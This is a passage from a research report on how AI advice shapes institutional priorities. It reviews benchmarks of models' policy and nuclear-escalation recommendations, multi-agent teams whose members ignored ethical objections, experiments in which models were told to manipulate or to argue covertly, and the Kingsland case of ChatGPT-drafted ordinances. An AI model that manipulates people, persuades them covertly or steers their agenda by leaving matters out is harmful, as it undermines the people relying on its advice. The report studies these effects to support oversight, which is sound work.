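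In *When Federal Agencies Pick AI Vendors, They Are Buying Different Policy Interpretations*, an article about the study, Carvão and colleagues report that Grok typically put more than 70% of its weight on a single heading. ChatGPT and Claude were more than twice as likely as Grok to recognise that a policy had several goals. For example, all three models described the Biden administration's rule on which countries could access the most powerful American AI as a national security document. When given the detailed checklist, ChatGPT and Claude also identified the rule's cybersecurity safeguards, compliance requirements and audits, but Grok still treated it mainly as an export control. An official who relied on Grok might never have asked whether the audits were working.

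The article argues that the pattern is not just a product of the prompt, because it appeared in both sets of documents. That does not follow, since the prompt had the same structure both times. The full paper more carefully limits the finding to this way of asking.

The study also cannot show which model read the policies best. The researchers compared the models with their own scoring system, which measures how closely a policy's text matches a description of each item in meaning. They acknowledge that such systems can push scores towards the middle, which would make almost any policy seem to have several goals. They also chose the weights by judgment. Testing counts for 25% of the safety score and whistleblower protection for 10%, but another team could reasonably have chosen differently.

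### Business advice and how far context changes it

Romasanta and colleagues gave seven leading models pairs of business strategies and asked them to choose one from each, running every pair 50 times per model. Nearly all the models favoured making a distinctive product over competing on cost, using AI to help workers over replacing them, and the long term over the short term. The only choice on which they differed much was between exploring new markets and improving the existing business.

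The researchers then ran more than 15,000 trials on ChatGPT with different prompts. On the choices about distinctive products and helping workers, no prompt change lowered the share of usual answers by as much as 2%. On the other five choices, answers moved by 22% on average, largely because of changes in the order of the options. In another 15,000 trials, describing different kinds of company, from technology start-ups to hospitals, moved answers by only 11% on average. When ChatGPT did not have to choose, it often recommended doing both.

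Romasanta and colleagues call this pattern "trendslop" and see it as a bias towards fashionable ideas. They may be right, but they had no panel of managers for comparison. Managers read many of the same business books and might have chosen the same strategies. The researchers also assume that a neutral adviser would split its answers evenly, but one strategy may suit most companies. A stronger test would be to give the model a company whose figures clearly favour competing on cost and see whether the advice changes.

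*Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models repeatedly ranked AI first among the options they recommended in several fields. This matters to any institution that asks a model where to invest.

Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, tested whether pressure could reverse a model's recommendation. Each of 20 scenarios offered a choice between option A, which serves a business aim, and option B, which fits the values that AI developers train into models. In one scenario, contamination in a food factory is below the legal limit but rising. The company can keep producing and monitor the contamination (A), or stop and find the source (B). Park ran each scenario 50 times with neutral wording and 50 times under each of three pressures: duty to shareholders, a financial crisis and strong competition. A recommendation counted as reversed if the model chose B at least half the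 time under neutral wording but less than half the time under pressure.

| Model | Reversals | Average share choosing B, neutral wording | Average share choosing B, under pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama before alignment training | 20 of 30 | 58% | 43% |
| Llama after alignment training | 5 of 57 | 92% | 82% |
| GPT-5 mini | 15 of 60 | 100% | 74% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1 of 60 | 100% | 98% |

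In alignment training, a developer adjusts a model towards values such as safety and honesty. Park concludes that this training makes the model's recommendations much harder to shift, and that organisations cannot solve this problem with better prompts.

To measure how hard a reversal is, Park uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. If a model chooses B with probability p under neutral wording, the least change that brings it to an even split is

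κ = −½ ln(4p(1 − p))

This is 0.51 when p is 90%, 1.61 when it is 99%, and 2.76 when it is 99.9%. The results for the aligned Llama model fit the idea. Two of the four scenarios with κ below 0.3 reversed under at least one of the pressures, but none of the nine with κ above 1 did.

The reversal rate, however, depends heavily on where a model starts. GPT-5 mini moved 26 percentage points on average, compared with 15 for the unaligned Llama model, but reversed far less often because it had started at 100%. Evaluators should report the size of the movement as well as the number of reversals. The pressures were also only short additions to a simple prompt, so a detailed brief might move the models more. Firmness can also be a virtue, since a good safety manager would not change their mind about contaminated food just because the company was short of money.

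Park also asked both Llama versions to rank five groups with competing claims on a company, in eight situations such as cutting costs. Before alignment training, the model put shareholders first in 69% of rankings and customers first in 8%. After training, it put shareholders first in 28% and customers first in 42%. The rankings were about as uneven as before, so the training had mainly changed which group came first. A company that switched between these two models could get a different order of priorities without anyone deciding on it. Both versions are small and fairly old, so the percentages probably do not apply to current models.

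### Foreign-policy advice

Foreign-policy benchmarks vary the country that receives the advice. An early example, *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025), tested seven models, now outdated, on 400 scenarios. The models tended to recommend more forceful action to the United States and Britain than to China and Russia. Their recommendations also depended on which options they were given. When the only choices were to use force or not, Gemini 1.5 Pro recommended force to the United States and Britain more than half the time. When it could also recommend threatening force, it mostly chose that.

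The nuclear benchmark of August 2026 covers 151 scenarios and about 380,000 responses. In the crisis scenarios, the share of answers that recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models. Nearly all of these answers recommended threats. Averaged across models, the share was 31% when the advice was for North Korea and 10% when it was for the United States, the lowest of the nine countries. In the 2025 benchmark, the United States was among the countries given the most forceful advice, but the two studies used different models and options, so comparing them doesn't show that models' advice to it has become less forceful.

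A model's advice may differ between countries because their strategies differ, not because the model is biased. Pakistan, for example, threatens early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack, so advice that fits its strategy will look more aggressive. A model's leaning on one subject may also be a poor guide to its leaning on another. GLM and Gemini both rejected cooperation on arms control about 70% of the time, but in crises GLM was among the most forceful models and Gemini was the most likely to recommend no escalation.

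Wording had a smaller effect than country in this benchmark. Adding sentences about a threat to the state's survival and a possible nuclear strike significantly raised the share of nuclear answers for only three of the eight models, by at most 8 points. But in *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026), a study of a simulated dispute over Greenland, all eight models escalated more when the prompt primed them for coercion, and framing the dispute in terms of norms strongly reduced escalation. An evaluator who tested only one wording could therefore misjudge how readily a model escalates.

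### Teams of AI agents

Most of these studies test one model at a time, but institutions also use teams of AI agents that divide up a task. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, April 2026) compared the two arrangements on 12 tasks. In ten, the AI worked as a consultancy. Agents with roles such as research director, cost analyst and web-search intern emailed one another and wrote a proposal for a client. The researchers based these tasks on cases in which American regulators had taken action against companies. One client was a bank that wanted to grow, and in the real case a bank had pursued growth through discriminatory lending. The other two tasks were to write software that recommends news articles and software that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis.

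With Claude Opus 4.1, the teams did better on business goals than a single agent but worse on ethics, which the researchers measured mainly by how well proposals followed Anthropic's constitution. People who rated 74 of the proposals without knowing their origin also gave the teams lower ethics scores, averaging 0.38 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.72 for single agents. Single agents refused more often, and each refusal earned a perfect ethics score, but this explained only about 22% of the ethics gap in the main comparison.

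The transcripts suggest two causes. Agents with a narrow job, such as financial projections, did not consider the ethics of the whole plan. Other agents did raise concerns, but their teammates ignored them and then stopped copying those agents on emails. This is agenda-setting inside the team, because the objections did not reach the agent that wrote the proposal.

The gap varies by model and task. With the newer Claude Opus 4.5, the teams' disadvantage on ethics shrank from 0.48 to 0.05 in the consultancy tasks and almost disappeared in the sepsis task, but it did not shrink in the news task. Two GPT models showed no similar overall gap, and one of them scored low on ethics whether it worked alone or in a team.

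This experiment measured ethics, but dividing up the work could affect priorities in the same way. Suppose three agents in the invented city each summarise one department's complaints for a fourth agent, which writes the memo. Each of the three sees about 80 complaints about mould and may leave them out as minor, although a single agent with all 240 might have noticed the pattern. A team could also do better than a single agent if one member were assigned to look for problems that cross departments. Evaluators can find out only by auditing the whole team with the roles and instructions the institution will use.

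### Limits of the audit

A model's answers can lean toward certain options without changing what anyone decides, so finding out how its advice affects people's decisions requires experiments with people.

Requests in real use also come with far more context than test prompts do. The model may have an institution's standing instructions, last year's plan and weeks of messages from a chief of staff about buses. Jensen and colleagues warn that a model with its own instructions, documents and tools may behave differently from the one they tested. An institution can reduce this problem by repeating the audit with its own set-up and with requests from its files. It should repeat the audit whenever the vendor updates the model, as Park also recommends.

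A panel's answers depend on who is recruited. Carvão and colleagues, for example, interviewed 24 experts, most of them based in the United States and all found through the researchers' own networks or referrals from other interviewees. In the invented audit, a panel of housing officers would probably have listed mould more than 50% of the time, and a panel of transport planners less often. Evaluators can recruit several groups and report each one's results separately. They should also report how much panel members disagree. If half the officials list mould, a model that always omits it differs from the group, even though a competent official could have written any one of its memos.

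Models may also recognise a test and answer more carefully than they would at work. This matters most for a model that is hiding an aim, but a developer may also have trained an ordinary model to be even-handed on questions that look like published tests. A test is harder to recognise if it uses real requests, with their typing errors and irrelevant attachments left in. The institution can also compare the audit with memos the model has already written for its staff. If mould appears in half of the test answers but in none of the real memos on similar complaints, the audit is a poor guide to what the model does at work.

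## Experiments on how AI advice changes people's decisions

Researchers have run several large experiments on how AI changes people's opinions, forecasts and small financial choices. These give an idea of how much AI can influence one person and how long the effect lasts, but none measures what an institution puts on its agenda.

### Persuasion in one conversation

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides some of the strongest evidence that AI can change minds. The researchers compared AI models with human persuaders in four experiments with 6,923 people. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a persuader for about 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again. The researchers did not tell them whether the persuader was a person or an AI.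 A comparison group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

AI moved opinions by about 13 points more than the neutral chat did. It beat elite debaters, including four world champions, by 4.6 points and professional canvassers by 5.9. In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with the neutral chat, AI raised the average gift by 21 pence and canvassers raised it by 7.

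The AI's advantage seems to come from quantity. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared within a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to the debaters' speed and length, it did no better than debaters they had coached. The number of checkable claims also predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones. An adviser that makes far more points than anyone else in a planning meeting might therefore have more influence, even if its points are no better.

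Five to ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Hackenburg and colleagues leave open whether repeated conversations would sustain the change or add to it.

People also respond differently when they know they are talking to an AI. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments on matters of opinion, such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. All the participants talked to an AI, but the researchers told some of them it was a person. Those who knew it was an AI argued back less and changed their minds more, apparently because they saw little point in trying to persuade it. Officials usually know when they are using AI, so experiments that hide this from participants may underestimate AI's effect on officials.

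### Manipulative replies and changed minds

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) examined whether a model that manipulates more also changes more minds. The study tested Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Each participant considered a public policy, an investment or a health supplement. Some then read cards with one-sided arguments. Others talked to a model with a hidden goal and an instruction not to deceive, and the rest talked to a model explicitly told to use manipulative techniques, such as appeals to fear or guilt.

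The table gives the share of people who switched sides, among those who had started out on the opposite side.

| Subject | Cards | Model with a hidden goal | Model told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Investment | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Health supplement | 46% | 41% | 55% |

In the policy experiment, telling the model to manipulate raised the share of manipulative replies from 8.8% to 30.3%, but did not significantly increase the share of people who switched. An evaluator who audited only the replies would probably have expected a large difference in switching, which is a good reason to follow an audit with an experiment on people.

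Actions changed less than opinions did. About 15% of participants who had discussed a policy with either version of the model gave up some of their bonus for a related cause, compared with 12% of those who had read cards. This difference could be due to chance. Results also varied by country and subject, so a model's effect on private investors does not reliably predict its effect on a transport department.

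### Deliberative polls as a standard

Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026), in *DeliberationBench*, propose judging whether AI's influence on opinions is welcome, and not just how large it is, by comparing it with the effect of a deliberative poll. Organisers of such a poll survey a random sample of citizens, give them balanced briefing materials, have them discuss the issues in small groups and question competing experts, and then survey them again. If talking to a model changes opinions in the same directions, that is some reason to think its influence is benign. People can accept this standard without agreeing on which opinions are right.

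In one experiment, 4,088 Americans each talked to one of six models. Three-quarters discussed a policy topic and the rest discussed travel. The models were not instructed to persuade, yet about 44% of those who discussed policy said the conversation had changed their views. Across 65 proposals, the policy group's average opinions tended to shift in the same direction as in four earlier deliberative polls. The travel group showed no such pattern. The six models had very similar effects.

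Unlike the polls, however, the conversations with AI did not bring Democrats and Republicans closer together. Hewitt and colleagues suggest this may be because models are more likely than people with opposing views to tell users what they want to hear, but they did not test this explanation. If they are right, committee members who each prepare with a chatbot may lose some of the benefit of arguing with one another.

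The standard can't yet be used to judge an agenda, because the poll organisers had already chosen the proposals and briefing materials. A council could adapt it by giving a citizens' panel the same reports and complaints as the model and asking the panel to name its own priorities.

### Competing advisers in a forecasting game

Liu and Sinchaisri (2026), in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, gave 69 online participants a task closer to an official's. In their City Manager Game, participants made a forecast about a municipal task, received numerical advice and then made a final forecast. The researchers labelled the advice as coming from an employer's AI system, a personal AI or a human expert. The final forecast can be described as a weighted average:

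final forecast = w₀ × own first forecast + w₁ × employer's AI + w₂ × personal AI

When participants saw advice from both AI systems, they gave about a third of the weight to their own first forecast and the rest to the two AIs' advice. In rounds where getting the personal AI's advice took an extra step, some participants never tried to get it and others tried but failed. An AI's influence therefore depends on how often its advice reaches people as well as on how much they trust it.

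The game also tested an adviser that adjusts its advice to offset another adviser's error. Suppose the true figure is 100, a participant first guesses 130, and the personal AI advises 120. If the participant gives equal weight to their own guess and each AI's advice, accurate advice of 100 from the employer's AI leads to a final forecast of about 117. If the employer's AI advises 80 instead, the final forecast is 110, which is closer to the truth. In the game, such adjustments reduced the average error but did not remove it.

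Less accurate advice can therefore lead to a better decision. But an employer could use the same method to steer staff towards any figure it preferred, and testing only the final forecasts would not show why staff had changed them.

### Eight weeks of covert argument

These experiments lasted minutes or hours, while an institution may take advice from the same model for months. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, came closer to this situation. They built a chatbot for everyday use and recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota. After participants had used it for four weeks, the researchers divided 3,160 of them at random into three groups:

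- For 1,422 people, the chatbot covertly argued against their view of universal basic income, a policy of regular cash payments to everyone.
- Another 1,106 people used the unmodified chatbot.
- The remaining 632 also used the unmodified chatbot, but in the final survey they had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

The covert instruction let the chatbot add one or two sentences about basic income, at most once per conversation, when a subject such as jobs or taxes made the mention natural. The researchers chose basic income because few Americans have firm views on it and it is relevant to many everyday subjects. They paid participants for each week with at least ten conversations.

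| Outcome | Eight weeks of covert argument | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift on a three-question scale | 0.034 standard deviations | 0.36 standard deviations |
| Shift in support for a $1,500 monthly payment | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |
| 95% interval for the shift in support | −1.6 to 3.7 points | 16.9 to 24.9 points |

The 1-point estimate is compatible with no effect at all. The shift on the three-question scale was statistically significant, but only just.

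The effect was small partly because the subject seldom came up. People in the covert group had about 65 conversations each, and only about two of those mentioned basic income. After five weeks, two-thirds of the group had seen no mention of it. The researchers then gave everyone an economics news story and suggested economic topics to talk about, but 40% of the covert group still never saw the argument.

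To estimate the effect on those it did reach, Velez and colleagues divided the average effect by the amount that the treatment had raised the share of people reached, which was 51 percentage points:

0.034 ÷ 0.51 ≈ 0.07 standard deviations

This is only about a fifth of the effect of one open conversation, so rarity can't be the whole explanation. The mentions were also brief, with a median of 54 words on basic income per conversation, compared with 212 in the open one. People whose earlier conversations had suggested more openings received more than twice as many covert arguments as those with few openings, but their views did not change more.

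Participants in the covert group also rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and were slightly less willing to keep using it. The researchers conclude that a company would have to argue more often or more forcefully to have a larger effect, which would make it easier to catch. That is convincing for advocacy but probably less so for omission, because a user can notice an unwanted argument about basic income much more easily than a missing paragraph about mould.

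### What the experiment shows about accumulation

The weekly surveys showed no sign that the effect was growing. This is good evidence that occasional covert remarks do not add up to a large change in opinion within eight weeks. But two remarks in eight weeks are hardly repetition, so the experiment provides little evidence about an adviser who repeats the same emphasis in every briefing.

How much the effect of repeated exposure builds up depends on how much of it remains at the next exposure, as with the yearly budget shifts in the earlier invented example. Velez and colleagues collected some evidence on this before their main experiment, when they paid participants to discuss social media with a chatbot that gave either a favourable or a balanced account. The favourable version moved opinions by 0.168 standard deviations, and about 60% of that remained three weeks later.

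At a steady rate, this would leave about 84% of the effect from one week to the next. Weekly conversations of equal strength would eventually add up to about six times the effect of one, since 1 ÷ (1 − 0.84) ≈ 6. This calculation is rough, and later conversations would probably have less effect because people would already know the arguments. But it shows that effects could plausibly accumulate when people discuss a subject regularly, even though the covert experiment did not find this.

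The difference between 21 points and 1 is also partly due to timing. The researchers measured the effect of the open conversation immediately, while people in the covert group might have seen the last remark weeks before they were surveyed. The researchers had planned another survey four weeks after the final one but cancelled it because the covert effect was so small, so nobody knows how much of the 21 points would have lasted. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, most of the change was gone within months.

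AI's influence could be larger or smaller in an institution than among these chatbot users. It could be larger because a chief of staff who asks a model for a memo on the year's priorities raises the subject directly, so it doesn't have to come up by chance. The memo may also go into next year's files and affect decisions even after everyone has forgotten the arguments. The influence could be smaller because colleagues can challenge the memo, while most people use a chatbot alone.

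### What these experiments leave unmeasured

In all of these experiments, the researchers chose the question in advance. If eight weeks of remarks about basic income had led people to worry more about poverty without changing their view of the policy, their answers to the questions about basic income would not have shown it. An easy improvement would be to begin surveys with an open question, such as "What should the government deal with first?"

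The experiments also measure individuals and not institutions. Akbulut and colleagues acknowledge that their method only partly addresses the manipulation of groups.

Most participants were also members of the public. The debaters and canvassers in the persuasion experiments were trying to persuade others, so their results do not show how easily AI would change experts' minds. Among the people being persuaded, AI's advantage over human persuaders was 5.4 points for those who knew more about the issue and 7.0 for those who knew less. This weakly suggests that knowledge reduces AI's advantage without removing it.

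### A proposed experiment with planning teams

A better test of agenda-setting would have practitioners prepare a plan together. The design that follows is a proposal, and its numbers are invented.

Teams of four, made up of people such as council officers and policy analysts, spend four two-hour sessions on an annual plan for a fictional city. The sessions are a week apart. Every team gets the same departmental reports and 3,000 complaints. Researchers randomly assign 25 teams to each of four conditions:

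| Condition | Purpose |
|---|---|
| No AI | Shows what teams do by themselves |
| Ordinary model | Shows the effect of normal AI advice |
| Model with a hidden emphasis | Shows how far someone who controls the model's instructions can move the plan |
| Model with the same emphasis, disclosed at the start | Shows whether knowing about the emphasis protects the team |

The model could be told to pay more attention to problems that involve several departments. It must not invent facts, because the aim is to measure the effect of selection, not of false information.

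The teams list problems in the first session and work out causes and options in the second. Before the third, they receive new reports with extra data on whatever they have prioritised so far, like those a real department might produce. They rank the options and finish the plan in the fourth. Half the teams whose model has a hidden emphasis switch to the ordinary model after the second session. If the emphasised problems stay in these teams' plans, the effect probably survived through their own documents and discussions. If the problems disappear, the effect depended on the model continuing to raise them.

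A researcher then removes references to AI from the drafts and puts them into a common format. Two coders, who are not told which team used which model, record the problems, framings, options and rankings in every draft, using the indicators proposed earlier. They may still recognize AI-written prose in some drafts. The software also records which complaints each team opens, to show whether people search less once they have a memo.

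Each team produces one plan, so 100 teams provide 100 observations and not 400. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the usual 5% level, the number of teams needed in each condition is approximately

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the shares of plans that include a given problem. If AI reduced the share with mould from 50% to 10%, about 17 teams per condition would be enough, though the formula is rough for such small groups. Detecting a fall from 50% to 40% would take about 384. Researchers could get more from each team by scoring many problems at once, and they should use documents from several fictional cities so that the result does not depend on one set.

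Suppose mould appears in 12 of the 25 plans written without AI, 4 of the 25 written with the ordinary model and 17 of the 25 written with the hidden emphasis. The ordinary model would have reduced the share by 32 percentage points, with a 95% interval of roughly 8 to 56. With the hidden emphasis, the share would be 20 points higher than without AI. An instruction that officials never see could therefore change a city's agenda.

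### Demand effects, consent and debriefing

Participants sometimes behave as they think the researchers want, which is called a demand effect. A team that guesses the study is about AI might follow the model to be helpful, or reject its advice to look independent. Researchers can reduce this risk by describing the study as a comparison of ways to prepare a plan and never mentioning the problems they are tracking. At the end, they should ask participants what they thought the study was testing. Adding a model with the opposite emphasis would not solve the problem, because a team trying to be helpful would follow either model.

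Hackenburg and colleagues argue that effects lasting for months are hard to explain as people saying what researchers want to hear. A later survey could check for this here by asking participants individually to name the city's main problems.

A hidden emphasis also makes consent difficult, because people must agree to something the researchers can't fully describe. Velez and colleagues told participants in advance that they might encounter persuasive information. Researchers running the team experiment could similarly tell everyone that some of the models have special instructions. This would make people warier, so the measured effect might be smaller than in an office where staff had no warning. Officials would probably also need their employer's permission, but using a fictional city would keep confidential documents out of the study.

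After the last session, the researchers have to explain to participants what they did. Akbulut and colleagues did this with a video, written information and a compulsory quiz. There is some evidence that corrections work. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) found in experiments with 3,996 Americans that later corrections could reverse the effect of an AI that had argued for conspiracy theories (*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*).

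Selective emphasis may be harder to correct than a false claim because there is nothing to retract. Researchers should therefore show each team every major problem in the documents, mark which ones the model emphasised and which it left out, and let the team revise its plan. The size of the revision would show how easily people can undo the influence.

Once participants have been debriefed about the emphasis, the later survey can no longer measure its lasting effect. Delaying the debriefing for several months would solve this, but officials might take a distorted view back to their real jobs. It is better to debrief everyone immediately and use the later survey mainly to compare the teams that had the ordinary model with those that had no AI.

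### Recruiting experts and making the setting realistic

Officials are expensive participants. Paying 400 of them for eight hours each would cost about £448,000 at the £140 an hour that Hackenburg and colleagues paid their canvassers. Researchers could test the materials on public administration students first, but they should not assume that officials would respond the same way. Researchers should also spread professions evenly across the conditions.

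The study could exaggerate AI's influence because the fictional city has no newspapers, elections or angry tenants, and the teams get most of what they know from the documents and the model. It could also underestimate that influence, because participants have eight hours to think about one plan, while a busy chief of staff might skim the model's memo and forward it. Actors could make the setting more realistic by playing a sceptical councillor or a tenants' association with its own count of mouldy flats. If most teams put mould back on the agenda after seeing the tenants' count, this would suggest that ordinary outside pressure can correct the model's omission.

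Even a realistic simulation would not show how often officials ask AI for this kind of advice. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, warns that the ability to persuade may not lead to meaningful real-world influence. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, goes further and argues that the persuasive power found in studies has not appeared outside them. The public would probably not see a change in a ministry's internal priorities, but the same caution applies to planning experiments. To predict what happens in real councils from the result, researchers need to know how often officials ask models to set priorities and how much of the answer reaches the final plan. Randomised trials in working institutions could then test whether the effect is similar there.

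## Finding where AI enters an institution's records

Chat logs, drafts and minutes can show how often officials ask AI for advice and how much of the answer reaches the final text. Complete chat logs give the most detail, but outsiders almost never get them. Estimating how much of an institution's published text AI wrote is much easier, but it reveals little about where the ideas came from. Neither kind of evidence proves that AI changed a decision, because the institution might have made the same decision without it.

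### The Kingsland chat logs

In autumn 2026 the reporter Steven Hsieh sent more than 150 public-records requests to over 120 American local governments, asking for the chatbot sessions their officials had used in writing laws. Some governments refused, citing legal privileges. Many were still searching when Hsieh's article appeared in November, and a handful had sent screenshots of a few sessions. Only Lee Spell, the city manager of Kingsland, Georgia, handed over a full export of his ChatGPT history, according to Transformer's *Rewrite this as a new ordinance* (2026). It contained 1,974 sessions from November 2023 to September 2026, all on a free account.

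Kingsland has about 20,000 residents. Spell has managed it since 2014 and often does work that a lawyer, grant writer or communications officer would do in a larger city. *Vers des municipalités pilotées à l'IA ?* (Guillaud, 2026), a French summary of the investigation, describes how Spell's use of ChatGPT grew. At first he used it a few times a week, mainly to revise emails and do other routine tasks. By spring 2025 he was using it several times on almost every working day, and for more important work. ChatGPT drafted rules on zoning exceptions, benefits for city staff and even the city manager's own powers.

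In late 2025 Spell heard talk of a possible data centre in Kingsland, which had no building standards for one. He wanted rules to address concerns about energy, water and the environment. He found regulations that DeKalb County, Georgia, had proposed, and on 23 December he told ChatGPT, "Rewrite this as a new ordinance for the City of Kingsland, Georgia". ChatGPT produced a draft in under a minute. It wrote or edited most of the document, including the preamble, the standards for water and noise, and the rules for testing generators. Guillaud reports that Spell accepted its further suggestions within minutes and added no wording of his own.

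The council passed the ordinance 3–0 on 9 March 2026, with one member absent. Before the vote, a council member praised the work of whoever had put it together. AI Governance Institute's *ChatGPT Wrote Kingsland's Laws. No One Was Told* (2026) notes that nobody had told the council about the AI drafting and that the city had no written policy on AI.

Eleven days after the vote, a businessman applied to rezone about 700 acres of former timberland for an industrial park that could include data centres. Residents objected. *City Manager Prompts ChatGPT* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that Spell had not held the public hearing that state law requires. While drafting replies to residents, he told ChatGPT to "reword this without sound like we broke the law". *Kingsland to reconsider data center rules* (News4JAX, 2026) reports that by early May city staff had decided that the ordinance needed more work.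 They questioned how it fitted the zoning rules and whether the city had skipped steps before adopting it. The city manager apologised, and the city considered suspending the ordinance for 90 days, but the council later rescinded it. *Georgia city manager used ChatGPT to draft a data center ordinance* (Downing, 2026) adds that the ordinance referred to a zoning district that the city reportedly does not have.

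### Who contributed what in Kingsland

ChatGPT wrote much of Kingsland's recent legislation, but it contributed differently at different stages of a decision. For each problem, the table shows which person or system raised it, which framed it, and which supplied the provisions.

| Episode | Raised the problem | Framed it | Supplied the provisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data centres | Spell | Spell and DeKalb County | DeKalb County and ChatGPT |
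| Tiny houses | Spell | Spell, who named his aims | ChatGPT |
| Water backflow | Spell | Mostly ChatGPT | ChatGPT |
| Fees and inspections for backflow | ChatGPT | ChatGPT | ChatGPT |
| Anti-discrimination policy | Spell | Federal law | ChatGPT |

Spell opened all of these subjects, so a count of the items that AI proposed first would show little influence on the city's agenda, except for the backflow fees. In October 2025 Spell simply asked ChatGPT to draft an ordinance on backflow, in which waste water or rainwater runs back into pipes. ChatGPT wrote a first version and offered to turn it into a full ordinance with a preamble, definitions and a transition plan. Spell said yes 40 seconds later. ChatGPT then suggested a companion resolution on fees, inspection schedules and deadlines, followed by a guide for staff and water customers, and Spell accepted both. The session lasted about three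 minutes, and Guillaud writes that the city approved the package almost word for word.

The fees reached the city's agenda because of a change in how ChatGPT ended its replies. From April 2025, it ended more than half of its replies to Spell by proposing a specific next step, which he did not always accept. An evaluator with the full log could count the proposals and acceptances, then check how many accepted proposals became items for the council.

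ChatGPT had most influence on details that Spell's prompts left open. For the ordinance on tiny houses, he asked for rules that would limit the effect on existing neighbourhoods and keep the new district attractive, and ChatGPT supplied the details. Hsieh asked a planning official from another county to read the result, and the official found many of the rules vague. One required a minimum distance from other homes without specifying whether to measure from the nearest house or the edge of the property. When Hsieh asked what certain terms in another resolution referred to, Spell replied that one would have to ask GPT. Downing reports that the city's water superintendent did not recognise one of the water fees ChatGPT had written and called another a mistake.

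Spell says AI does not run the city. He told Hsieh that he and his staff review every ordinance and use ChatGPT's text unchanged only when it meets their needs. Much of this is plausible. He chose the subjects, he had sensible reasons for wanting rules on data centres, and elected councillors voted on the result eleven weeks after the first draft. Small cities have long borrowed one another's laws. Without ChatGPT, an overworked manager might have copied DeKalb's ordinance, changed the name to Kingsland, and sent the council something just as badly suited to the city.

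Sessions of three minutes or less are weak evidence against Spell's claim of human review, although the AI Governance Institute uses them that way. A session's length shows only how long the drafting took, and staff could have read the text carefully the next day. An unchanged text is also weak evidence. The anti-discrimination policy passed four days after a single prompt, with only the contact details changed, but a standard policy of this kind may have needed no other changes. The fees and the zoning district are better evidence, because a careful review should have caught them. They suggest that the review was poor in at least some cases.

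Kingsland may be unusual, since Spell was the only official who supplied everything, and those who refused might rely on AI more or less than he does. His export covers only one account, so it would not show what his colleagues asked their own chatbots. Other cases are known only in part. WSB-TV's *Use of AI in legislation puts county commission at odds* (2026) reports that two commissioners in Fulton County, Georgia, argued in September 2026 over agenda items that one of them said AI had drafted in full or in part. Wilkins mentions a member of Congress who accidentally pasted a chatbot's advice into the public record of a defence bill.

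### From log to draft to decision

An institution that has its own logs can code them systematically. The following procedure is a proposal:

1. Choose the decisions before opening the logs, ideally at random from everything the institution decided that year. Starting from the most striking chats would exaggerate AI's role.
2. Collect every dated version of each text, from the source documents and prompts to the drafts, minutes and final wording.
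3. Split the text into small units, such as a stated cause, a fee, a distance or a deadline.
4. Find the earliest record of each unit. Code its origin as a source document, a person's prompt, AI output that somebody requested, AI output that nobody requested, a later human edit, or unknown.
5. Follow each unit forward and record whether people kept, changed or rejected it.
6. Return to the source documents and list the important matters that never reached a draft.

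The source documents matter because AI may only have passed on what somebody else wrote. In Kingsland, a coder would have to compare DeKalb's proposal, ChatGPT's drafts and the adopted ordinance. If the missing zoning district was already in DeKalb's text, ChatGPT failed to remove it; otherwise, ChatGPT probably made it up. A coder who compared only the last draft with the ordinance would credit ChatGPT with everything DeKalb's planners had written.

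Here is how the coding might look for the invented city council and its memo on late buses:

| Unit | Earliest record | AI's part | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late buses as a priority | Transport department's report | Selected it for the memo | Council took it up |
| Congestion as the main cause | AI memo | Introduced it unasked | Stayed in the plan |
| Staggered school hours | AI memo | Proposed it on request | Staff removed it |
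| Start date in September | Staff edit | None | Stayed in the plan |
| Mould in rented flats | Residents' complaints | Left it out | Never reached a draft |

Coders who began with the adopted plan would miss the school hours, and so could not tell whether staff accept everything the AI proposes.

Origins are often debatable, so two people should code the same sample independently. Their raw rate of agreement can look better than it is. Suppose that they code 100 units, that each assigns 80 to AI and 20 to people, and that they agree on 84. Two coders who assigned units at random in those proportions would agree on 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of them. A standard correction, Cohen's kappa, compares the agreement above that level with the most there could be:

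(0.84 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68) = 0.5

On this scale, 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. With a result of 0.5, the coders should clarify their rules before anyone relies on the totals.

Developers already classify chats on a much larger scale. Anthropic's Economic Index, a regular study of how people use its models, classifies conversations by task complexity, the skill required, purpose, the AI's autonomy and whether the work succeeded. It would be useful to also record who first raised each subject. But a developer sees only the conversation, so only the institution could complete the later steps.

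### Estimating how much text AI wrote

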